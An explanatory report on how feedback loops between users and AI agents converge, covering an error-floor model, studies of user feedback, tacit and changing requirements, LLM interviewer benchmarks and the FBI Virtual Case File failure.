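V(t+1) = V(t) · (1 − dc) + b

Suppose the first draft has three errors. In each round, the user notices a share d = 0.6 of the errors, the agent fixes a share c = 0.8 of those she notices, and the revision introduces an average of b = 0.2 new errors. The average number of errors then goes from 3 to 1.76, 1.12, 0.78 and so on.

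The average never reaches zero. It approaches a floor at which each round adds as many errors as it removes:

floor = b / (dc) = 0.2 / 0.48 ≈ 0.42

Further rounds cannot lower this floor, but halving b would halve it. If the user paid less attention and d dropped to 0.3, the floor would double to 0.83. An error that the user cannot see, such as a breach of a rule she isn't thinking about, stays in the result. At the original d, one such error raises the floor to 1.42.

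The model also gives an estimate of how likely errors are to remain when the user finds nothing to object to. At the floor, the errors she could see but overlooks average 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.17. If errors occur independently and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of these errors remains even when she notices nothing wrong. The result also contains the error she cannot see, so it is certain to be wrong.

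Keeping d constant probably overstates the progress made in later rounds, because users are likely to catch obvious errors early and the ones that remain are harder to notice. In the model, the first draft also stops mattering after enough rounds, because the floor does not depend on V(0). In real chats, the first draft may have a lasting effect.

### The conditions for a guarantee

Taken together, the theorems and their exceptions suggest that a guarantee needs five things:

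- *A stable target.* The coactive bound compares every proposal with one fixed set of preferences. If the preferences move, as they often do in real projects, the bound has to allow for how far. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns how to summarise reviews for each reader, has a bound with a term for exactly this.
- *Informative feedback.* Each correction must recover a reasonable share of the shortfall, or at least point towards the target more often than not.
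- *A representation that can express the target.* The system needs a feature, or words, for everything that matters, or a way of acquiring them.
- *Exploration.* Somebody has to try alternatives that could expose a wrong guess. In coactive learning the user does this by supplying versions that the system would not have proposed. If she only comments on the draft in front of her, the system may stay in a steady state with a false belief.
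- *Corrections that persist.* The preference perceptron adds every correction to w and never discards one. A language model has no such running total within a chat, and it may return to an earlier guess.

A chat can succeed when some of these conditions fail, especially if the task is easy, but then no theorem promises success.

### How informative users' feedback is

The amount that a system can learn from a comment depends heavily on the kind of comment. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a problem with L steps and k options for each step. They measure its difficulty by, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier ones still leaves the value of the next one uncertain. Ignoring constant factors, with ten steps and five options per step, the difficulty is:

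| What the user says | Difficulty | With L = 10, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | k^L | 9,765,625 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should be | L | 10 |
| What all the steps should be | 1 | 1 |

So "wrong, try again" is nearly useless in a large problem, while a specific correction can make the same problem manageable. Xu and colleagues' guarantee also requires unbiased feedback, meaning that the true account of what the user wants must fit her feedback, on average, at least as well as any false account. A coordinator who keeps approving rotas that break the late-shift rule violates this requirement, because her approvals fit an account with no such rule.

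Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, investigated why people give chatbots so little useful feedback. They cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which under 4% contained any feedback, though some of the others may have needed none. They interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research.

Many interviewees repeated or rephrased a request when the answer was poor. Others gave instructions such as "Improve the flow", which express dissatisfaction without identifying what to change. Sometimes they couldn't put the problem into words. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives". Another gave up after the system got basic things wrong more than twice. Several of the less experienced users had not realised they could give feedback.

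Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers, and each affects a quantity in the theory:

- *Common ground.* The chatbot loses track of the goal, so earlier corrections do not persist, and users abandon the chat or start again.
- *Verifiability.* Checking is laborious, so users skim. One described reviewing an answer as "more of a gut check". In the toy model, this lowers d.
- *Communication.* Users struggle to say what is wrong, and the chatbot seldom asks. This lowers α.
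- *Informativeness.* Users say too little for the system to act on, which also lowers α. The chatbot, for its part, sometimes changes things that nobody asked it to change, which raises b.

The interviews show how the α-informative condition can fail, but they don't establish how often it fails, because nobody measured α. Most of the experienced users also came from technology companies and universities, so they may well give better feedback than the public.

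Sharma and colleagues next tested whether a better interface would help. Twenty people each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let them comment on particular passages, compare versions and get help with wording their feedback. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%. The share that was clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants still wrote things like "Need one more version".

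The participants also wrote more than twice as much per turn, and nine of the twenty felt they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback. Their satisfaction with the output hardly differed, at 3.91 out of 5 with the new interface and 3.87 with ChatGPT. So the feedback became more informative by the researchers' measures, but the study gives no evidence that the texts came closer to what the participants wanted. With 20 people and only their own ratings of the result, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

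Some interviewees produced the kind of feedback that coactive learning needs, but the system never received it. They accepted a mediocre answer and repaired it themselves because that was faster than explaining the problem. The repaired version counts as an improved object in the theory, and Tucker and colleagues train their models on simulated edits of this kind. If the coordinator copies the rota into a spreadsheet and moves two names, the charity gets a better rota that week, but the agent has only the version she copied and can't tell from the chat that she changed it.

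## Needs that users do not state

Nobody told the agent about the late-shift rule because everybody at the charity took it for granted. People leave needs out for other reasons too, and which question brings out a need can depend on why it was left out.

### Why people leave needs out

*Unknown knowns* (2011) describes several ways in which a customer's knowledge can fail to reach the analyst. The customer may keep it back for personal advantage, may not realise that it is valuable, may try and fail to put it into words, or may not even be aware of having it. For the coordinator and her agent, it helps to separate five cases:

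- *The need seems obvious.* She doesn't mention the late-shift rule because she can't imagine anybody breaking it.
- *It is hard to put into words.* She can tell at a glance that a rota will cause friction between certain volunteers, but she couldn't write down how she knows.
- *It does not come to mind.* A delivery on the first Monday of each month needs two people. She is describing an ordinary week, so she doesn't think of it.
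- *She withholds it.* She never leaves one particular volunteer alone with the cash box, and she doesn't want to type the reason.
- *It does not exist yet.* She has no view on fixed or rotating shifts until she sees both.

A *tacit need* is a need that the user already has but does not state. An *unformed intent* is a preference that the user forms only on seeing options. The coordinator could reveal a tacit need by answering the right question or by reacting to a rota that violates it, but she can't report an intent she has not formed.

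Requirements researchers often sort the same material by who is aware of it. Gervasi and colleagues took up Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known and unknown unknowns and added the case he left out, the unknown known. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, use the resulting scheme, here with examples from the charity:

| Class | Customer | Analyst | Example |
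|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has said it | Has understood it | Who is free on which days |
| Known unknown | Has not said it | Knows or suspects there is something to ask | How many people each shift needs |
| Unknown known | Has it but does not pass it on | Does not suspect it exists | The late-shift rule |
| Unknown unknown | Unaware of it | Unaware of it | The insurer wants two people in the building after dark |

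How a need is classified depends on the analyst. An analyst who had built schedulers for hospitals would routinely ask about rest between shifts, so the late-shift rule would be a known unknown to them.

Sutcliffe and Sawyer's 2013 survey, *Requirements Elicitation*, compares how well different techniques reach each class of need. They think open-ended interview questions can reach both unknown knowns and unknown unknowns, and that observation finds unknown knowns partly by luck. They give workshops and prototypes only "limited potential" for either. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they are discouraging for chat-based work, where nearly every turn produces a prototype.

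### What a feedback loop missed at sea

A Norwegian case shows how regular feedback can miss tacit needs. DNV certifies ships, and about 1,000 surveyors use its software to plan inspections and report defects. To replace that software, the developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then tested their work with members of that group over video calls every two or three months. The developers had never had such close contact with users and called it "ground-breaking".

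Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, interviewed nine developers, managers and surveyors and spent more than 80 hours accompanying surveyors at work. They found that surveyors preferred to discuss problems with colleagues by phone and ignored the chat function that developers had designed for this. Surveyors relied on gut feeling, made decisions on the move, and spent much of their time talking to people on board. These conversations were essential to a good survey but almost impossible to record in a form. In interviews, surveyors made their job sound simpler and more orderly than it was.

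Nobody hid these habits, but surveyors had little occasion to show them in tests where they shared a screen from a desk instead of making decisions on a tanker. More rounds of the same test would probably have improved the menus but left the chat function in place. Sporsem and colleagues studied one company and did not measure whether their observations led to better software, so the case shows what feedback sessions can miss but not how much observation improves the software.

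### How common the problem is

The largest body of evidence comes from a family of surveys called NaPiRE. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) covers a round in which 354 organisations in ten countries took part and 228 completed the questionnaire. One person answered for each organisation, choosing the five most critical problems from a list of 21. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) gives the results for the 74 Brazilian organisations. Of these, 31 (42%) listed incomplete or hidden requirements among their five problems, and 12 ranked them first. The same number listed requirements too abstract to have one clear meaning, but only 3 ranked those first.

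These figures show what practitioners complain about, so they don't mean that 42% of projects miss a requirement. They probably understate the problem of tacit needs, because an organisation can't complain about a need that nobody has discovered yet.

*The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 24 experienced practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. Thirteen described difficulties with the people whose needs they were collecting, who, for example, had trouble saying what they wanted or were in conflict with one another. When people did not know their own needs, the main consequence was that elicitation took longer than planned. One practitioner described the late-shift problem almost exactly: stakeholders "took it for granted that some aspects would be developed" and never mentioned them, and some requirements were missing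 at the end.

### Ambiguity as a clue

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi noticed that ambiguity, which analysts usually treat as a defect to remove, often helped them in interviews. One of them interviewed 18 people in 34 sessions about software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, art history and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. The researchers collected 232 fragments of speech that the interviewer had found ambiguous because he could not make sense of them, saw several possible meanings, or had misunderstood them.

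In their explanation, the customer knows something relevant, k\*, but can't express it fully and says something related, k, instead. If k puzzles the analyst, asking about it can lead to k\*. One customer wanted an app to show how long a bus would take to arrive and also where the bus was. The interviewer could not see why the position mattered. When he asked, he learned for the first time that the customer wanted to know whether a delay came from distance or traffic, because in heavy traffic it might be better to travel some other way.

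According to the researchers' own classification, most of the ambiguities exposed tacit knowledge:

| What the ambiguity exposed | Software engineers | Experts in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit requirements | 59% | 15% |
| Tacit knowledge of the field | 12% | 61% |
| Tacit goals | 4% | 8% |
| Something neither side had known | 16% | 12% |
| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

The difference between the columns is plausible. Software engineers forgot to mention features they assumed the interviewer had understood, while a doctor or an art historian left out how their profession works. But the researchers developed their theory from the same fragments they classified, and they warn against generalizing from the numbers.

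The method also fails when the analyst misunderstands without noticing. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The interviewer assumed she meant the frequency of the movement, and learned that she meant its direction only because a later remark didn't fit that assumption. A language model that fills gaps with the most probable reading is prone to the same error, because a plausible reading gives it no reason to ask. And when the user says nothing related to the need, there is no ambiguity to notice, as with the coordinator, whose request contained no odd phrase that pointed to late shifts.

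### Language models as interviewers

An AI system that interviews users therefore has to raise topics that the request does not suggest. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models do this. For each of 101 detailed website descriptions, annotators wrote a short request that kept only the main functions. The omitted details became 632 "implicit requirements" about the site's content, its style and how users interact with it.

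Each model interviewed a simulated user, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. The simulated user was another language model that knew the omitted details but revealed one only when a question was relevant to it. To check this behaviour, the researchers replayed 33 recorded interviews with people, comprising 555 turns. The simulated user revealed something that the person had not in 8% of the relevant cases, and kept back something that the person had revealed in 13%. (Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways that matter more for later rounds.)

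The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the implicit requirements. The other six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, uncovered between 8% and 19% under the same conditions. All seven came out between mid-2025 and January 2026, so newer models may do better. The number of turns a model used didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 used almost all of its 20 turns and uncovered 13%, while Kimi K2.5 stopped after about six and uncovered 19%.

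Letting the models reason before each question made their questions more productive but did not reliably raise their overall scores. With reasoning, DeepSeek's share of useful exploratory questions rose from 0.47 to 0.62, but it ended its interviews after about six turns instead of eleven, and its overall score fell to 0.19.

No model uncovered more than 1% of the style requirements. DeepSeek uncovered nearly half of those on interaction and content, so its failure on style accounts for much of its low total score. Because the three kinds of requirement are roughly equally common, an interviewer who never asks about style cannot score much above two thirds, however good the other questions are.

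*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes OntoAgent, an interviewer that the same group built next. OntoAgent guides the model with a three-level tree of what an experienced analyst would cover. Experts supply the top level, which contains the broad aspects of interaction, content and style. The second level divides these into dimensions such as search or login, and the third divides each dimension into *slots*, single details to settle, such as how to sort search results. Each slot comes with a draft question. A language model fills in the two lower levels by reading descriptions of other websites, which the researchers kept separate from the 101 test cases.

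During an interview, the guide decides what to ask about and the language model decides how to word it:

1. Before the first question, OntoAgent ranks the parts of the tree by their relevance to the user's request.
2. After each answer, it ranks the remaining slots again in light of the conversation.
3. If the user rejects a dimension, for example by saying that the site needs no login, it drops all the slots below.
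4. If several questions in a row about one aspect find nothing, it asks whether the user has any other wishes there, and moves on if not.

OntoAgent uncovered 0.69 of the implicit requirements. When the researchers added its parts to GPT-5.1 one at a time, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.41 with the tree alone, to 0.58 with the initial ranking, to 0.64 with the repeated ranking and to 0.69 with the pruning. The comparison by type shows where the guide helped most:

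| Interviewer | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt listing common interviewers' mistakes | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.1 with OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The guide's advantage over the best prompt came almost entirely from style, with little difference in interaction and none in content. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.08 unaided and 0.63 with the guide. In the terms of the earlier scheme, the guide turns unknown knowns into known unknowns. The models could evidently ask a sensible question about colours or layout once something raised the topic, but they did not raise it unaided.

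Two features of the benchmark make this approach look better than it is. The simulated user can answer any relevant question at once, so the test covers needs that users left out because they seemed obvious or did not come to mind, but not needs that users withhold, can't express or haven't formed. The guide also came from the same collection of website descriptions as the test, so it reflects the kinds of detail that those descriptions tend to specify. A guide made from descriptions of shops and dashboards would have no slot for rest between shifts, but one made from descriptions of other scheduling systems probably would, and a single question might then reveal the charity's rule.

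When time is short, covering more topics also leaves less time to explore each one. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared 21 untrained interviewers who had AI support with 22 who had an hour's training but no AI support. The AI system wrote a script, tracked which topics the interviewer had covered and suggested follow-up questions on demand. Interviewers with AI support covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5) but asked about three times as many follow-up questions on each. Their interviews produced a somewhat larger share of detailed, low-level requirements. The study did not check which group came closer to what the interviewees needed. Follow-up questions would help with a need that is hard to express, but a need on a topic the interviewer skipped would remain unstated.

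### When the user has no answer yet

All of these interviewers rely on the user having an answer. *DISCOVERLLM* gives the example of a user who asks for an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone when the system asks, because they haven't yet formed a preference. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be restrained but personally revealing.

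Kim and colleagues represent this with a tree of intents that runs from general to specific, such as *an animal*, then *a pet*, then *a cat*. The simulated user starts with only the general ones and can talk only about those it has discovered. An intent becomes available for discovery once the user has discovered the one above it. After each response from the system, the user's state changes as follows:

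I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {available intents that the response names or satisfies}

Here I(t) is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn t. If the user knows only that the poem should include a pet, asking "What type of pet?" leaves the set unchanged. A draft about a cat, or a question that proposes one, adds *a cat* to the set. Several drafts about dogs can also bring the user closer to realising that the pet should be a cat, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want.

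The researchers used this simulated user to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The reward for each response was the number of newly discovered intents minus a length penalty of at most 1. Since each discovery added 1, a longer response never lowered the reward if it helped the user discover another intent.

They compared the result with CollabLLM, an earlier model whose developers simulated future turns of the conversation and rewarded responses for their later effects. CollabLLM had learned mainly to ask follow-up and clarifying questions, on the assumption that the user has a complete goal in mind. The scores below, for the versions based on Llama, give the percentage of intents discovered within five turns. They leave out intents that every model uncovered and those that none did:

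| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained for this purpose | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

Learning to ask clarifying questions made CollabLLM slightly worse than the model it started from. Prompting models to help users discover their intents had mixed effects. Qwen responded by offering concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Llama responded mostly with questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its score fell in all three tasks. The best version of DiscoverLLM alternated between offering several options and developing one of them, whereas the original Qwen model almost always revised a single draft.

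The experiment partly assumes its conclusion, because the researchers simulated a user who cannot answer open questions. It shows that a model can learn to help such a user, but not how many real users are like this. What the user wanted also existed from the start, because the researchers built each tree of intents by taking a finished story, article or drawing, listing the requirements it met and making them progressively vaguer. Even the best models' final versions satisfied fewer than 40% of the most specific intents.

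A study with 75 people is a better test of whether the approach helps. Each participant wrote a story, poem or personal essay over at least eight turns with one of three systems. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain Qwen model and 72% for Qwen with the written instruction. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants using DiscoverLLM also finished faster and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. Some felt that it had anticipated what they wanted. Others found the options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

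The model of the user also assumes that people never abandon an intent once they have discovered it. When the researchers read the 75 conversations, they found a genuine reversal in only four. This supports the assumption for a writing task that takes about 15 minutes. It provides little evidence about longer work, or about what people would have thought after using the poem, which nobody in the study had to do.

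### When a coding agent should ask

Showing options works when the user can recognise the right one, as with a tone of voice or a choice between fixed and rotating shifts. For a fact such as the number of people on a shift, asking is quicker and safer, because the coordinator can answer in a second but might overlook a wrong number in a finished rota. So an agent needs to judge whether information is missing and whether the user can supply it.

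Several recent benchmarks test the first of these skills. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks ambiguous by deleting information, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a simulated client before building the software. The benchmark scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the program it writes, so the results distinguish agents that never learned what the client needed from those that learned it but built the wrong thing.

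An agent also needs to judge when to ask, because always asking would annoy users whose instructions were already complete. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in how accurately they made that judgement. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

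In these tests, the request often visibly lacks information the agent needs. *AM-Bench* (2026) records an agent that had to filter bank transactions and asked which company to look for, where to save the output and what format to use. It could not have started without the company's name. The coordinator's request had no such obvious omission, so an agent could build a complete and tidy scheduler without noticing that anything was missing.

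*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which questions users can answer and which answers help the agent complete a software task. It warns that extra questions take effort to answer, and that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones by cluttering the material the agent works from.

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, a the chance that the user can answer correctly, L the time that a wrong guess would cost and c the time that the question takes. Asking saves time on average if

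p · a · L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 40% chance of guessing the size of a shift wrong, that the coordinator can answer 95% of the time, and that an error would take up an hour of her time. Asking her takes one minute and saves, on average, 0.4 × 0.95 × 60 minutes, or about 23 minutes. If the question is whether shifts should be fixed or rotating, the agent may guess wrong half the time, but she might have only a 10% chance of giving an answer she will stand by, and switching later may take five minutes. Asking then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 minutes, or 15 seconds, so the agent would do better to show her both versions.

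The rule applies only to questions that the agent has thought of. An agent can think of more by looking for needs in what people say about their work. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, gave a language model 12 interview transcripts from a cybersecurity company and a list of the company's software tools. The model proposed requirements that nobody had stated. For example, team leads spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, so it suggested software to transcribe and screen the calls. Two experts judged the proposals and, on average, considered 75% useful for automating work or saving time. But a useful proposal may be the model's own addition rather than a need the interviewees already had, and only the interviewees can say which.

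The coordinator's agent could do something similar with the rotas she used to draw up by hand. In the simplified charity with four volunteers, about 18% of random weekly rotas follow the late-shift rule, so four random rotas would all follow it only about once in a thousand times. If the agent read four old rotas and found no late shift followed by an early one, it would have good reason to suspect a rule and could ask her whether there is one.

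## Requirements that change during the work

Suppose the agent does ask about late shifts, and the coordinator adds the rule to the requirements file. In the spring the charity starts opening on Sundays, and she adds a Sunday shift. The two additions look alike in the file, but the late-shift rule fills in a need she left out of her original request, while the Sunday shift reflects a need that arose later. *Requirements drift* means any change in the requirements over time, whatever the cause, so it covers both. We need to know the cause to judge whether a loop is converging.

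### Four causes of a changed requirement

- *Discovery.* The user or the agent finds a need that already existed, such as the late-shift rule.
- *Change in the world.* Something happens outside the project, such as the charity opening on Sundays.
- *Change caused by the system.* People adapt to the delivered program and then need new things from it. Once the rota is online, volunteers start swapping shifts from their phones, and the coordinator needs a way to approve the swaps.
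- *Addition.* The analyst contributes something that nobody needed beforehand. The agent gives volunteers points for reliability, and the coordinator doesn't object.

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how programs evolve, is known for the idea that a program becomes part of the activity it supports and so changes its own requirements. If Lehman is right, the requirements for such a program never become final, no matter how carefully people collect them.

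In the notation K, S ⊢ R, discovery corrects domain knowledge K or requirements R that were wrong or incomplete from the start. A change in the world makes K or R out of date, and so can people's use of the program built to specification S. Addition puts a new requirement in R that doesn't meet any need.

Feedback brings the result closer to what the user originally needed only when it uncovers a need that was already there. The charity may benefit just as much when the agent adapts the work to Sunday opening, but in that case the charity's needs have changed. If needs keep changing, feedback can continue for years without the result getting any closer to meeting them.

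In a chat log, all four causes look the same, because each appears as a new instruction. As with change requests after delivery, the instruction reflects a discovery if the need already existed. This test is awkward for unformed intents. The coordinator didn't prefer fixed shifts until she saw them in a draft, so by this test the draft added the requirement, though she might well call it a discovery.

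### How fast requirements change

*Volatility* is the share of requirements that change in a given period:

volatility = (added + deleted + modified) / total

Suppose the charity's file contains 40 requirements, and in one month the coordinator adds two, deletes two and modifies four. Volatility is 8/40, or 20%, although the file still contains 40 requirements. The figure depends on how finely the team divides its requirements, so rates from different projects are only roughly comparable.

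A rule of thumb usually attributed to the software consultant Capers Jones has requirements growing by 1 to 2% a month. That sounds modest, but it compounds. At 1.5% a month,

1.015²⁴ ≈ 1.43

so after two years the specification is 43% larger than at the start. At 1% it would be 27% larger, and at 2% it would be 61% larger. Growth also understates volatility, because it ignores modifications and lets deletions cancel additions. The charity's file did not grow at all in a month with 20% volatility.

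Neither number depends on why the requirements changed. The month brought real progress if all eight changes were discoveries, but none if they were all additions.

### What thirty analysts made of one customer's ideas

Drift can begin before any software exists. It did in the experiment in which Ferrari and colleagues had analysts interview a fictional customer who had studied a set of user stories. The analysts were students, the system was for running a summer camp, and each interview lasted 15 minutes. Sorted by topic, the stories that 30 of the analysts wrote divide as follows:

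| Content of the analysts' stories | Average share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Already in the customer's stories | 30–38% |
| New content on one of the customer's topics | 54–62% |
| A topic the customer did not have | 12–20% |

The ranges are for the average, and individual analysts varied widely around it. Ferrari and colleagues counted a story in the middle row, "refinement", if it said something new and fell under one of five broad headings, such as personnel or communication. A refinement therefore didn't have to be one of the customer's own ideas in more detail, as the name suggests. For example, an employee's wish to swap shifts easily counted because the customer already had some ideas about personnel, although swapping was new.

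The emphasis also shifted. Registration and other administration for campers and parents took up 64% of the customer's stories but 26% of the analysts', while communication rose from 15% to 32%. Sixteen of the 30 analysts added requirements for security or privacy. Sixteen also made the campers users of the system, although many campers would be too young to own a phone.

The experiment supports only part of the conclusion that customers and analysts create requirements together. The analysts' lists contained many stories that were not in the customer's. But the customer could improvise when his stories gave no answer, and the researchers did not trace whether a new story came from his improvisation, from an analyst's question or from the analyst working alone afterwards. They accept that some analysts may have added stories just to reach the suggested total of 50 to 60. The conclusion also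 implies that the customer wanted what the analysts wrote, but nobody showed him the finished lists, so he had no chance to reject anything.

The percentages also omit the share of the customer's stories that reached the analysts, which matters as much for convergence as what they do measure, the share of the analysts' stories that came from the customer. An analyst could score 38% and still have missed most of what the customer wanted. The researchers matched stories by topic, not to individual originals, so they did not count these omissions.

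Some of the new content was probably discovered rather than added, because a real camp that stores children's details needs to protect them whether or not its administrator thinks of it. Giving small children accounts looks more like an addition.

In a second phase, each analyst tried at least five similar apps and wrote about 20 more stories. On average, between 28% and 42% of these were on topics the analyst had not covered before, and 13 analysts added maps or directions. Ferrari and colleagues see this as a way to make requirements more complete. It may be, but the customer took no part in this phase, so a feature taken from another app is only the analyst's addition until someone at the camp confirms the need for it. A language model that has learned from descriptions of thousands of apps can add such features without looking anything up.

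The experiment also gives some evidence that the final specification depends on the path taken to reach it. One customer with one set of ideas ended up with 30 different specifications, and Ferrari and colleagues point out that these could lead to different systems.

### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to put a web interface on its old investigative software. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI dropped that plan and asked for a new system, the Virtual Case File, to replace paper case files throughout the bureau. SAIC delivered a first version in December 2003, but the FBI did not accept it. The FBI ended the project in March 2005 after committing about $170 million.

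The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), found that requirements were "ill-defined and evolving as the project progressed". Trilogy was the wider programme that included the Virtual Case File. One of its managers estimated that its scope had grown by about 80%. That is 1.4% a month over the 42 months from June 2001 to the end of 2004, or 2% a month over 30 months. Trilogy was a notorious failure, yet its growth rate was within the ordinary range under the rule of thumb. This is a rough check, since it relies on one person's estimate of scope.

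According to Route Fifty (2005), SAIC documented 399 requirement changes from the FBI in one 18-month period, or about 22 a month. That count means little without the total number of requirements, because 22 changes a month would be 2% of 1,100 requirements but 22% of 100.

The requirements changed for several reasons. The September attacks were a new event that shifted the FBI's priorities towards preventing terrorism. The case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, led to stricter requirements by exposing security weaknesses that already existed but had gone unnoticed. One project manager also told the auditors that the original plan to replace five applications rested on an assumption by the FBI's IT managers, not on an objective evaluation of what the organisation needed. The Virtual Case File would have completely changed how agents set up case files, so using it would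 probably have led to further requirements, but it never went into general use.

In February 2005, SAIC told a Senate subcommittee that its developers had asked FBI agents what they needed and turned the answers into designs (*Senate Hearing 109-76*). According to SAIC, the agents often rejected the result and demanded changes, which then affected related parts of the software. SAIC had an obvious interest in blaming its customer, but investigators for the House Appropriations Committee also learned that FBI officials had declined to set formal acceptance criteria (*Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File*, 2005). One official described the bureau's attitude as "I'll know it when I see it."

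This made people's judgement on seeing the result the only target, and more than one person was judging. Between November 2001 and the audit, 15 key IT managers worked on Trilogy, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. SAIC told the Senate that each change of management brought new interpretations of the requirements. In such cases, the requirements may change with the people interpreting them, even if the need stays the same.

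Drift explains only part of the failure. When the FBI listed 17 deficiencies in the first version, SAIC replied that some were new requirements. The federal office that managed the contract divided the list into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changes and the rest were faults to fix. The office was acting for the FBI, so it may have leaned towards calling things faults. But SAIC itself estimated that finishing the first version would cost $56.5 million, of which only $4.7 million was for changes. Outside engineers also found 37 basic design flaws. In one, a backup server sat directly below the server it backed up, so a spilled can of soda could disable both. These figures cover the problems that remained at the end, not the cost of earlier redesigns.

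The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract. The FBI had already tried this on a small part of the Virtual Case File project. In 2004 it agreed with SAIC on fixed requirements and acceptance criteria for a pilot of one function, the electronic approval of documents. SAIC delivered the pilot that December. Officials considered the delivery a complete success, and the House Appropriations Committee's investigators gave sound requirements as one of the reasons. Yet the investigators also listed the pilot's failure to meet users' needs among the reasons for ending the project. Freezing the requirements let SAIC deliver what was specified, but agents still had no system for managing their cases.

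Freezing the requirements earlier would also have caused problems. If the FBI had frozen them in 2001, it would have received a web interface for software it no longer wanted to keep. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the design was well under way before the FBI's intelligence mission expanded, so it left out what that mission required.

### Whether models follow a user who changes course

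In a chat, a language model usually has to work out the current requirements from the conversation, which still contains outdated instructions alongside their replacements.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models do this. A changing goal normally makes an answer hard to mark, so they built each conversation backwards:

1. They took a task with a known correct answer and separated what the user wants done from the details.
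2. A language model invented an earlier history, with different values for some details or a related task that the user might have wanted first.
3. A simulated user then played the history forwards and ended by wanting the original task, so the original answer still applied.

The simulated user could make three moves. If it were the coordinator, it could *reveal* a detail by mentioning for the first time that each shift needs two people, *revise* a detail by moving the early shift from eight o'clock to nine, or *switch* task by asking for an email to the volunteers once the rota was ready. Only the last two moves change the goal.

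These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right:

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising a detail lowered GPT-5.5's scores only a little. Its software score rose, but only by two tasks out of 50. Switching lowered its score by 11.5 points in maths and 15 in database queries. Tack and colleagues describe switching as consistently the hardest move, but in search GPT-5.5's score fell far more when the user revealed details late. The effects don't simply add up, since its database score was higher with all three moves than with switches alone.

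All nine models in the study scored lower in maths, database queries and search when the conversation combined all three moves. In software engineering, three models, including GPT-5.1, dropped to zero. Tack and colleagues found that several agents reached their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by reading and searching the code. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200, scored no lower. The zeros therefore probably reflect the tool-call limit as much as any failure to follow the user.

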